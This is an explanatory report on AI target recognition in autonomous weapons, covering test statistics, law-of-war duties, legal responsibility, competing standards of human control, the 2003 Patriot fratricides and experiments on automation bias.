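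Scale matters even when weapons don't interact, because two hundred munitions running the same software will usually make the same mistake given the same sensor input, whereas two hundred human crews tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two programs each misidentify 1% of civilian vehicles. One errs more or less at random, while the other always misidentifies a model of water tanker that makes up 1% of the traffic. They would get the same score in a test, but the second program would endanger the tanker drivers on every trip, and using another copy of it to confirm the target would not catch the error.

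A separately trained model is a somewhat better check. Venkat and Anjali sent a drone's 16 best candidates from each picture to a larger model on the ground, which raised the share of people found from 44.9% to 53.7%. False detections also fell on average, but the change varied so much between locations that it could have been due to chance.

### What 300 successful trials prove

A weapon with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent trials without a failure. So if a weapon passes all 300, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero or even as low as one in a thousand.

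If no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one of 300 trials fails, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers can run a classifier over thousands of stored pictures in an afternoon, but they can't fire thousands of missiles. Simulation is cheap and can cover situations too dangerous to stage, but as Shaya notes, simulated radar pictures still differ from measured ones, so using them adds another mismatch between test data and real use.

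Three hundred frames from one video of one lorry are closer to one independent trial than to three hundred. Venkat and Anjali examined a public collection of thermal images in which the training and test sets shared recordings. On that split, a small detector found 32.7% of the people. When they kept whole recordings out of training, it found 12.3%. They call the comparison exploratory. In the copy they used of a second collection, 66 of the 103 test images were exact duplicates of training images.

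The result also applies only to the software that was tested, and only in conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred successful trials over a desert provide little evidence of how the system will perform over a coast. If engineers retrain the model afterwards, the count of successes should strictly start again from zero, so it matters a great deal what the Pentagon treats as a "substantial" change.

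### Tests that find more

Researchers can make testing more informative in several ways, many of which take little extra work. They can keep whole places out of training, as Venkat and Anjali did, and set the threshold before looking at data from those places. They can repeat the test with the target blanked out, which according to Shaya takes one extra training run and shows whether the software relies on the background. They can also make conditions harder step by step to see where performance breaks down. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) does this for drone detection with ten levels of fog.

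Testers should report the worst result as well as the average, because an average can hide a severe failure in one condition. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models on 133 kinds and degrees of image damage and records the largest drop in performance.

Testing should continue after a system enters service, because conditions keep changing. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) found that road tests of self-driving cars differed from week to week, for example because of temporary roadworks. It measured the differences and reweighted old results to predict performance in two later periods to within 1%. Armed forces could do something similar if they recorded the conditions of each use. But the method needs some experience of the new conditions, so it would not help much with a trick or landscape that nobody had met before.

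Known gaps in reference data and testing can also be turned into operating rules. A radar operator always knows the viewing angle, so Shaya proposes that the system compare it with the angle of the nearest reference picture for each vehicle type and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large. A similar rule could stop the airfield battery from firing automatically in thicker fog than its testers had tried.

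Outsiders can rarely tell whether armed forces do any of this. Liezenga and colleagues used footage that only members of their project can access, and the vehicle pictures in van Woerden's study are also private. Armed forces seldom publish error rates for targeting systems in service, partly to avoid helping an enemy. Fielded systems may be considerably better than the public experiments suggest, because armies have their own training data and can combine several sensors. They may also be worse, because field conditions are usually messier than a test. Venkat and Anjali describe how Manzini and Murphy took a detector that had found 84% of people on a benchmark and ran it on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman. It produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

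### People also make mistakes

Defenders of these systems reply, correctly, that human soldiers make terrible mistakes too. Most of the patterns that Lewis and Ilachinski describe are human errors, in which people fixated on a target and missed a passer-by, or followed the wrong car. The two analysts think AI could prevent some of these errors by warning a crew that someone has entered the area or that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the original one. When AI is used this way, a false alarm may only delay an attack. Recognising vehicles in radar pictures is also hard for people, and Ramirez notes that analysts may need months of training and years of practice.

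The reply shows that software need not be perfect, but not that it is good enough. A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes, sensors and time to decide. Targets would be as rare as they are in the field, and some scenes would come from places new to both. The comparison would also test people working with the software, because most forces use it that way and people may accept its output too readily. It would count missed targets separately from civilians wrongly marked as targets, and report results for the worst conditions as well as the average.

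The comparison would also have to count total harm as well as the error rate per attack. If software halves the share of attacks that hit the wrong people but lets a force carry out three times as many attacks, the number of mistaken attacks rises by half. No armed force appears to have published such a comparison for a targeting system it uses.

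## What does the law of war require when software takes part in an attack?

The law of war requires people to judge whether a target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and what they can do to reduce that harm. It does not require a weapon that never makes mistakes. Software can supply many of the facts, but the duties stay with the people who plan and order the attack and with their state. Governments agree on these points but disagree about whether the general rules are precise enough for a weapon that picks its target when its crew can no longer observe it.

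Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, contains close equivalents. *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), a study by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists ten rules on distinction, three on indiscriminate attacks, one on proportionality and seven on precautions.

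### Forty minutes over an orchard

Suppose a crew has the loitering munition that searches a five-kilometre square for one model of rocket launcher. At noon, drone pictures show six of these launchers in an orchard beside a country road, with no civilians nearby, and the crew launches the munition. This version has no radio link, and it can search for up to forty minutes before it strikes or ends its search. The crew's information about the road could be out of date by the time of the strike, for example if a bus pulls up beside the orchard at 12:25.

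| Rule | What people must judge | What software can supply | What software cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the target is a military objective | The vehicle's type, position and movement | Reliable knowledge of what people are using an ordinary vehicle for |
| Proportionality | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Blast estimates, counts of people and traffic | The launcher's importance to the commander's plan |
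| Precautions | Which feasible steps would spare civilians, and whether to call off the attack | A last look before the dive, an automatic abort | Responsibility for choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit |
| Protection of soldiers out of the fight | Whether a soldier is surrendering or helpless | Signs such as raised hands | Much of the context that gives those signs meaning |

Under the protocol, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify targets and weigh harm. Here that means the commander who authorises the mission and the staff who set its limits. The United States argued in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that a weapon may make factual determinations, such as whether an object matches a target, without having to make legal ones. On this view, only a munition's users can comply with the law, so it is a mistake to ask whether the munition itself "complies".

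### Distinction

Attackers may direct an attack only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher qualifies by nature, so the crew can make most of the legal judgement before launch and leave the software to recognise a shape. If the munition hits a crane lorry instead, the legal question is whether the planners did "everything feasible" to verify the target, which includes finding out how often the software confuses the two.

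A civilian fuel lorry is harder to classify than a tank because it may carry diesel to an artillery unit at noon and to a hospital half an hour later, and it looks the same on both trips. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC considers the risk of mistakenly attacking a civilian object significantly lower when the targets are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

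The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. The protocol does not specify the software's confidence threshold for marking a target. High overall accuracy is a poor guide, because when real targets are rare, most of the objects the software marks may still be civilian.

An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Whether "any launcher of this model in 25 square kilometres" is specific enough is debatable. Draft articles by the United States and six allies would accept an intention to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.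 Its *Rolling text* (2025) concentrates on effects, and would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". A crew that had studied the orchard could probably meet both tests, but would have difficulty meeting the second if it sent the munition over a town it had not looked at.

### Proportionality

Even against a lawful target, nobody may launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law gives no formula for weighing the two, but the commander must still estimate them before attacking. With an autonomous munition, that estimate has to cover the munition's entire search for a target.

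Suppose three cars an hour use the road, and each spends one minute close enough to the orchard for the blast to hit it. A car is then in danger about 5% of the time. With four people in each car, a strike exposes 0.2 civilians on average, although any one strike exposes either nobody or a whole carload. A commander might reasonably accept that risk to destroy a launcher that is shelling a city. If fighting nearby turns the road into an escape route with 60 cars an hour, the average rises to four civilians, and accepting the risk may well no longer be reasonable.

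The law judges the commander on what a reasonable person would have expected at launch. The launch may have been lawful, despite its terrible result, if nobody could have foreseen the refugees. But if shelling of the next village had begun that morning, the commander should have expected people on the road.

Software can count cars and model blast better than most officers can, but the military advantage of a strike depends on facts outside the camera's view. Destroying a launcher that has run out of rockets brings less advantage than destroying one about to fire, and the advantage would also shrink if friendly infantry captured the orchard at 12:15. Some military lawyers reply that the rules require an analysis but not that a human perform it, so a capable enough machine could do it one day. The GGE's December 2025 text instead calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". On either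 view, the commander in the orchard example has to do the analysis in advance, because a munition that only recognises a shape does not perform it.

### Precautions

Those who plan an attack must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. In the orchard example, they could limit the search to ten minutes, shrink the search square to exclude the road, or use a munition with a radio link. They must also warn civilians of an attack that may affect them, "unless circumstances do not permit". A warning here would give the crews time to drive the launchers away, so the exception probably applies.

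If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one whose destruction endangers civilians least. Henckaerts, in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, lists this duty as customary in wars between states and "arguably" in civil wars. If five of the launchers are deep among the trees and the sixth is beside the road, an officer choosing from a picture would have to pick one among the trees. The munition dives at the first match it finds, so nobody makes that choice unless engineers have programmed the weapon to prefer targets far from the road.

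The duty to stop an attack is the hardest to apply. Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The crew cannot see the bus arrive at 12:25, so nothing becomes apparent to them. The better view is that a commander who gives up the ability to cancel must justify that choice under the duty to take precautions before launch. If the crew's ignorance were enough to satisfy the rule, a force would benefit from not looking. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two of the last check, while the munition may strike forty minutes after it.

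Autonomy can also reduce the risk to civilians. Unlike a shell, the munition has a camera, which passes over the road at 12:25. If the software can reliably detect a bus and abort the dive, the munition may be safer than a shell. The United States argues that the law may even encourage weapons with such features when they put civilians at less risk.

### The soldier who has stopped fighting

Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on a person who is surrendering, captured, unconscious or too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It protects anyone the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances" should recognise, as out of the fight. A related rule forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

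If the three-man crew of one launcher climbs down at 12:20 with raised hands and a white cloth, the men are no longer lawful targets, but the launcher is still a military objective. Software that recognises only the launcher does not detect the surrender and treats the scene as it did at noon. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander must count these men when weighing expected harm, because the protocol's proportionality rule mentions only civilians.

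A munition that targets people directly would have to detect the change itself. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, doubts that it could. She told NPR, in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), that current technology does not understand "contextual signals" as a human does. Raised hands are fairly easy to detect, but a wounded man lying in a ditch may look identical from above to a sniper, and telling them apart may depend on knowing whether the person has moved in the past ten minutes. Soldiers also misjudge such scenes, and some enemies fake surrender, which the law forbids. But a soldier can shout, wait or take a prisoner, which a diving munition cannot do. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violating the law.

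### Legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review concerns the weapon in general, so approval does not make any particular launch lawful. For the loitering munition, lawyers would ask whether crews can direct it at military objectives, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether any treaty bans it. They might approve it for open country but not over towns. Article 36 does not specify how to conduct the review, and it is unsettled whether software that only recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare" that needs one.

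The treaty duty binds the protocol's members, which numbered 175 in June 2025 according to the online encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign it. Several of the countries most active in military AI are therefore not bound by the treaty duty. American forces review their weapons anyway, because Pentagon policy requires it.

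*The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that Article 36 wrote down an existing customary duty to apply the law in good faith, so its requirement would bind every state. Turkey rejects that kind of reasoning. Its delegate said in September 2026, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript, that each state would conduct the reviews described in the GGE's text under its own obligations, and that accepting the text did not make it settled customary law.

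Membership does not guarantee a review either. The ICRC's undated web page *Review of new weapons* notes that only a few countries are known to have formal review procedures. The GGE's December text used "should" for the reviews and described them as something states do "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the reviews are already a legal obligation for many states. By September the paragraph on reviews apparently used "must", which is why Turkey wanted its interpretation on record.

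Software complicates the legal review because a weapon that uses it, unlike an ordinary shell, can change after the lawyers have finished. If engineers retrain a munition's recognition model to find fuel lorries, they may also alter how it responds to buses, and a review limited to lorries would miss that change. Under the GGE's text, states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Lawyers would need new test results to judge whether an impact is significant, and by then they would have done much of the review.

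Learning during a mission is worse, because the munition that strikes at 12:35 would no longer be the one that lawyers examined. If a hundred munitions learned separately, each would become a different weapon. The GGE's text says that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Freezing the model before launch is the simplest way to comply. This makes the weapon somewhat less adaptable, but the lawyers' findings still apply to it in flight.

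### Who is responsible for a wrongful strike?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with sufficiently autonomous weapons nobody can fairly take the blame. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A war can be fought justly, he held, only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He then considered three candidates:

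- The programmers are not to blame if they warned that the system might act unpredictably, because some unpredictability is part of what autonomy means.
- The commander is not to blame if the order did not determine what the machine chose.
- Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody can justly be held responsible for what they do. He had in mind machines that learn and reason far more freely than a munition that searches for one shape, and his argument weakens as the weapon becomes more predictable.

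#### Command responsibility

Command responsibility, strictly defined, makes a superior answer for crimes by subordinates that the superior knew about, or had enough information to foresee, and did not try to stop. A munition is not a subordinate and commits no crimes, so the doctrine applies to it only by analogy. The stronger argument is that commanders answer for their own decision to launch. Hinds takes this position in WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that the commander remains accountable and that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

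Sparrow's claim of unfairness overlooks that a person who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk deserves blame even if they cannot predict exactly what will go wrong. If the risk was reasonable, though, the commander has done nothing blameworthy. War crimes also generally require intent or, on some readings, recklessness, so an honest mistake is seldom a crime.

#### State responsibility

Article 91 of the protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable for compensation if it breaks the rules. Nobody has to find a guilty individual, which helps when hundreds of engineers, testers and officers each contributed a little to the error. The GGE's text supports this position by stating that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must investigate incidents.

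But a state owes compensation only if it has breached the law. If its forces took every feasible precaution and still hit the bus, many lawyers would find no breach. Others would say that the state broke the rule of distinction by striking a civilian bus, whatever its soldiers believed. Even if the state pays, there may still be no individual to blame, which was Sparrow's concern.

#### Negligence

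People can also be at fault for carelessness. Under the American draft articles, combatants who rely on autonomous functions must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether their reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. The due diligence requirement would cover an officer who used last month's traffic figures, or one who sent a munition tested in deserts to an orchard. International courts rarely punish negligence, so enforcement would fall mostly to military discipline and national law.

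Negligence does not cover errors that no careful person would have foreseen, but it does reduce the number of errors that count as unforeseeable. A commander who uses recognition software in a landscape unlike its training data cannot call a failure unforeseeable just because nobody predicted which vehicle would be hit.

| Why the munition hit the bus | Command responsibility | State responsibility | Negligence |
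|---|---|---|---|
| The commander knew from tests that it often confuses buses with launchers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Nobody tested it on buses, although buses use the road | Covered only if the commander had warning signs | Probably covered | Covered |
| A fault appeared that careful testing would not have found | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered |

Sparrow is therefore right about the last row, but the gap in responsibility is narrower than his argument suggests, and it also exists for ordinary weapons. If the tail fin snaps on a bomb that was in good condition and the bomb lands on a house, there may be nobody to blame. Whether it is worse for a machine to choose the victim than merely to miss is a moral question rather than a legal one. The law could still provide compensation for the victims. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that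 states should be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. A rule that went further and made states pay regardless of fault would extend compensation to victims of unforeseeable errors.

The American draft would instead forbid designing weapons for engagements that "would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators". This assigns responsibility in advance but does not explain why a commander who took every reasonable care would deserve blame.

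### Is existing law enough?

Existing law covers autonomous weapons, but no binding rules have been written specifically for them. News reports sometimes call the weapons unregulated, as WUWM did in November 2026, which is accurate only in the sense that they lack specific binding rules. The United States maintains that existing law already provides the framework, and Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) lists Russia, India and Turkey as supporters of that view. Israel agrees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026). The ICRC says the law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons. More than 100 states asked for new law at the November conference, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*.

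The American case rests partly on history. Aegis and Patriot have selected and engaged targets for decades without legal controversy, and the United States fears that new bans would hold back precise weapons and leave armies with cruder ones. A paper it submitted to the conference adds that states can update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratify it. (The Bulgarian article *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре* (2026) summarises the paper, drawing on *Newsweek*.) The history is good evidence for missile defences, but much weaker evidence for weapons used in an orchard beside a public road, where many civilian vehicles look like targets.

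Supporters of new law can cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. States wrote it even though a general ban on unnecessary suffering already existed, and it spared each army from having to decide for itself whether that ban covered these weapons. Supporters can also cite Turkey's statement, which shows that governments differ somewhat on what "existing law" means. The ICRC wants limits that go beyond current law, including one that would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

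Existing law applies to every question raised by the orchard example, but it settles only the clear cases. It forbids a forty-minute search over a crowded market and allows a short one over empty desert. Between those, it does not specify how old the noon picture may be when the munition strikes, or what duties a crew has toward civilians it has made itself unable to see. Two careful commanders could read the same articles and reach opposite decisions. The ICRC's limit would remove some of that uncertainty, but while the munition could still attack the launchers, it could not attack a civilian lorry loaded with rockets, which is a lawful target today. Opponents of a treaty could also reduce the uncertainty by publishing non-binding guidelines with specific limits on time and area.

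## What does human control mean, and can people exercise it?

Human control means that people decide what a weapon may attack, know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to decide sensibly, and answer for the result. Most governments accept this, but they disagree about whether someone must decide on each attack or may set limits in advance and then launch the weapon. There is little evidence on whether people can exercise this control in practice. The evidence available suggests that a person who approves a machine's choices adds little protection without time to check them and information from another source.

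### Three standards

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that takes its name from the treaty rule on weapons reviews. In 2013 British ministers were promising Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 had described a drone that searches for a type of target, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire without asking anyone. Its writers thought this would be legal if the control system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 (2013), in *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, asked the government to explain what it meant by control and proposed three minimum requirements:

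- Information. The operator and the planners know the target area, the purpose of the mission, why the system has suggested a particular object, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and later.
- Action. A person does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

Article 36 wanted this control over "individual attacks". One attack may cover several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon makes a series of attacks that each need a fresh look at the target and its surroundings. The group argued that setting the mission's parameters is not enough, because someone always sets them. The standard permits a strike by a remotely piloted drone or a missile fired at a chosen tank. It is less clear about the guns that defend ships against missiles. The usual justification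 for those guns is that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs. Article 36 did not reject that argument, but it wanted governments to define the limits. According to *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), Parallel Parliament's record of a House of Commons debate that June, a British minister said only that a person always sets the parameters of such automatic modes.

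The phrase "meaningful human control" soon spread without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that it could then mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. For example, a navy with a well-tested gun and a working off switch controls the weapon, even if nobody controls a particular shot.

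The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard permits attacks that nobody approves individually, as long as they stay within the time and area the commander intended. It requires judgement but not control, so the commander may have no power over what happens after launch. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's wording falls far short of what campaigners want.

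The Geneva drafts combine the two in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy used a similar phrase, calling weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", as UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports. The Geneva wording requires more human involvement where the risk to civilians is greater, so it can permit an automatic missile defence far out at sea and still require someone to approve each strike in a town. States were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025). A year later, Turkey said it did not read the wording as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript.

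The three standards give different answers for the same weapons:

| Case | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgement | Context-appropriate judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchard munition, which nobody can recall | Fails, because nobody learns why it chose a particular object | Passes if the time and area match the commander's intention | Depends on the surroundings, and is harder to meet beside a road |
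| An operator approves each strike after two seconds with a blurred picture | Fails for lack of information | Unclear, since the directive sets no minimum picture quality or viewing time | Doubtful, but again with no fixed minimum |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself | Unsettled | Passes | Probably passes at sea |

### Parts of control that someone can check

An inspector cannot measure whether control is "meaningful" or "appropriate", but can check its parts.

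- Limits on target type, area and duration. Testers can place a matching vehicle just outside the permitted square, or present one just after the time limit, and see whether the weapon leaves it alone.
- Knowledge of how the system behaves. Operators can predict what the weapon will do in scenes they have not seen before, and testers can compare the predictions with the results. This shows more than a certificate that the operators attended a course.
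- Time to decide. The system's logs can show how many seconds passed between the alert and the last moment for refusing. The force also needs to know how long a trained person takes to check such a target properly.
- Power to abort. During exercises, instructors can order an abort at random moments, with the enemy's likely jamming, and count how often it works.
- A named responsible person. The mission record should show who authorised the attack and what that person knew, and the person must have had the authority to say no.

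The parts of human control depend on one another. An abort button is of little use to a crew with no picture of the target. A person named as responsible who lacks time, knowledge and the power to stop the attack takes the blame but has no real control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

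The orchard munition has firm limits on target, area and duration, and its crew may know it well. They can take as long as they like to decide whether to launch it, but they cannot abort the attack afterwards.

### Before launch or at the moment of attack

Control before launch lets several people study the map and traffic, ask a lawyer and argue about the limits, and enemy jamming cannot undo their work. However, their information gets older while the munition searches. Approval at the moment of attack relies on a fresh picture, but often only one person sees it, in a hurry, over a radio link that may fail.

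The choice therefore depends partly on how fast the scene changes. A picture taken at noon may still be reliable at 12:40 over empty ocean, but on a road with buses it may be out of date in a minute. A force can also use both methods. The commander could limit the orchard search to ten minutes, an operator could confirm the target, and the munition could break off the attack if it lost the link. However, an enemy with a good jammer would then save its launchers by cutting the link.

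The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven put less weight on timing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions for such control. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

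If a bus stops beside the orchard, the commander would see that as a reason to hold fire. A munition tracks that reason if it detects the bus and breaks off the attack, but not if it recognises only launchers, however carefully the commander drew the search square. Tracing fails if the engineers know the software confuses crane lorries with launchers but assume the crew will notice, while the crew has never heard of the problem.

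These conditions explain why pressing a button may not amount to control, and why an automatic defence may still be under control, but they are hard to turn into a test. Nobody can list every reason a commander might have for holding fire, and some, such as friendly infantry having just captured the orchard, are outside the view of the munition's camera. The conditions also don't specify how many reasons a system must respond to. They are probably more useful to designers, who can ask which reasons their system will miss, than to inspectors who need a pass mark.

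### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the crew believed they were defending themselves and fired on the system's recommendation. Both airmen aboard the Tornado died. In the second case, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

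The Army general in charge of air defence training was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation", so he asked for a study of how his branch had reached this point. Researchers from the Army Research Laboratory read the inquiry files, interviewed staff and watched crews train. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American units had fired in 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes.

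The problems began long before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but engineers did not fully correct this and instructors did not teach crews about it. Crews practised fixed drills, and units often put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. Patriot's culture emphasised reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". Over 25 years the crew's job had also gradually changed from operating the equipment to supervising it, while training and procedures stayed much the same. Hawley argues that supervision is effective only if soldiers make the final decision to fire, which they do not do when they accept the system's recommendation uncritically.

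Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, emphasises the equipment more. The electronic friend-or-foe system worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries had weak links to other units that might have corrected their mistakes. The panel also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation as unsuited to the war. In 30 days Patriot faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. It mistakenly engaged only about one in 20,000 of those flights, but these two mistakes made up nearly one in five American engagements because enemy missiles were so rare.

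Another explanation is that the decisive choices were made even earlier. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases in which software decisions by senior purchasing officials and contractors did much to create the risk of an accident. Hawley partly agrees, since he traces the crews' failings to decisions that software engineers and trainers made years before. In its introduction to a later paper by Hawley, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures (CNAS, 2017). Having a crew in charge did not stop the errors, but with these other possible causes, the shootings cannot show how much trust in automation contributed by itself.

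People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). More human control would not have helped, because the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

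### Experiments on automation bias

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Researchers have studied this bias for decades in aviation and medicine, but rarely in military tasks.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest military-style experiment (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023), with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to decide. In most of these ten rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human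 analyst", and the instructions described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from the AI, people who knew least about AI changed about 20% of their answers, those with a modest background in AI changed 25%, and those with the most extensive background changed 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that greater knowledge corrects this.

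The result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because the 23% includes people who rightly accepted good advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

In their follow-up, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin look at wrong advice separately. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey (2022) who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

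| | Cadets | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |

The researchers think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, so they needed advice less. The estimates in the last row adjust for practice scores but cannot adjust for everything that changed between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots became common. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit and had not yet served as officers.

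The study also reports that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice in about 45% of rounds. The researchers call this "algorithm aversion", but caution that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI. The rejection figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which people had already given the answer that the AI recommended and kept it because they agreed. The 702 young adults did five easier rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, about the same number.

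Neither experiment closely resembled conditions in a command post. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but an operator often sees the software's label first and may never form an independent view. The experiments did not test whether people notice a threat when the software raises no alert. Nobody's life was at stake, so participants may have been either more careless or less anxious than real crews.

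Better software may make supervision harder, because a crew that has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next one. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Some remedies look promising. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin summarise suggests that the best designs make people verify the machine's output independently, and that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. Targeting experts quoted in the Bloomberg report suggest also using software to check people's work, by comparing each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies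 for a person to review.

### Three minutes or three seconds

A person who must approve 20 engagements has three minutes for each if they are spread over an hour, but three seconds for each if they all arrive within a minute.

An operator with three minutes may have time to look at the picture, ask another unit what it can see and check whether anyone has entered the area. Three seconds is enough to read a label and press a button, but it is less than half the shortest time limit in the aircraft experiments, where participants only had to recognise a shape, not consider civilians or military advantage.

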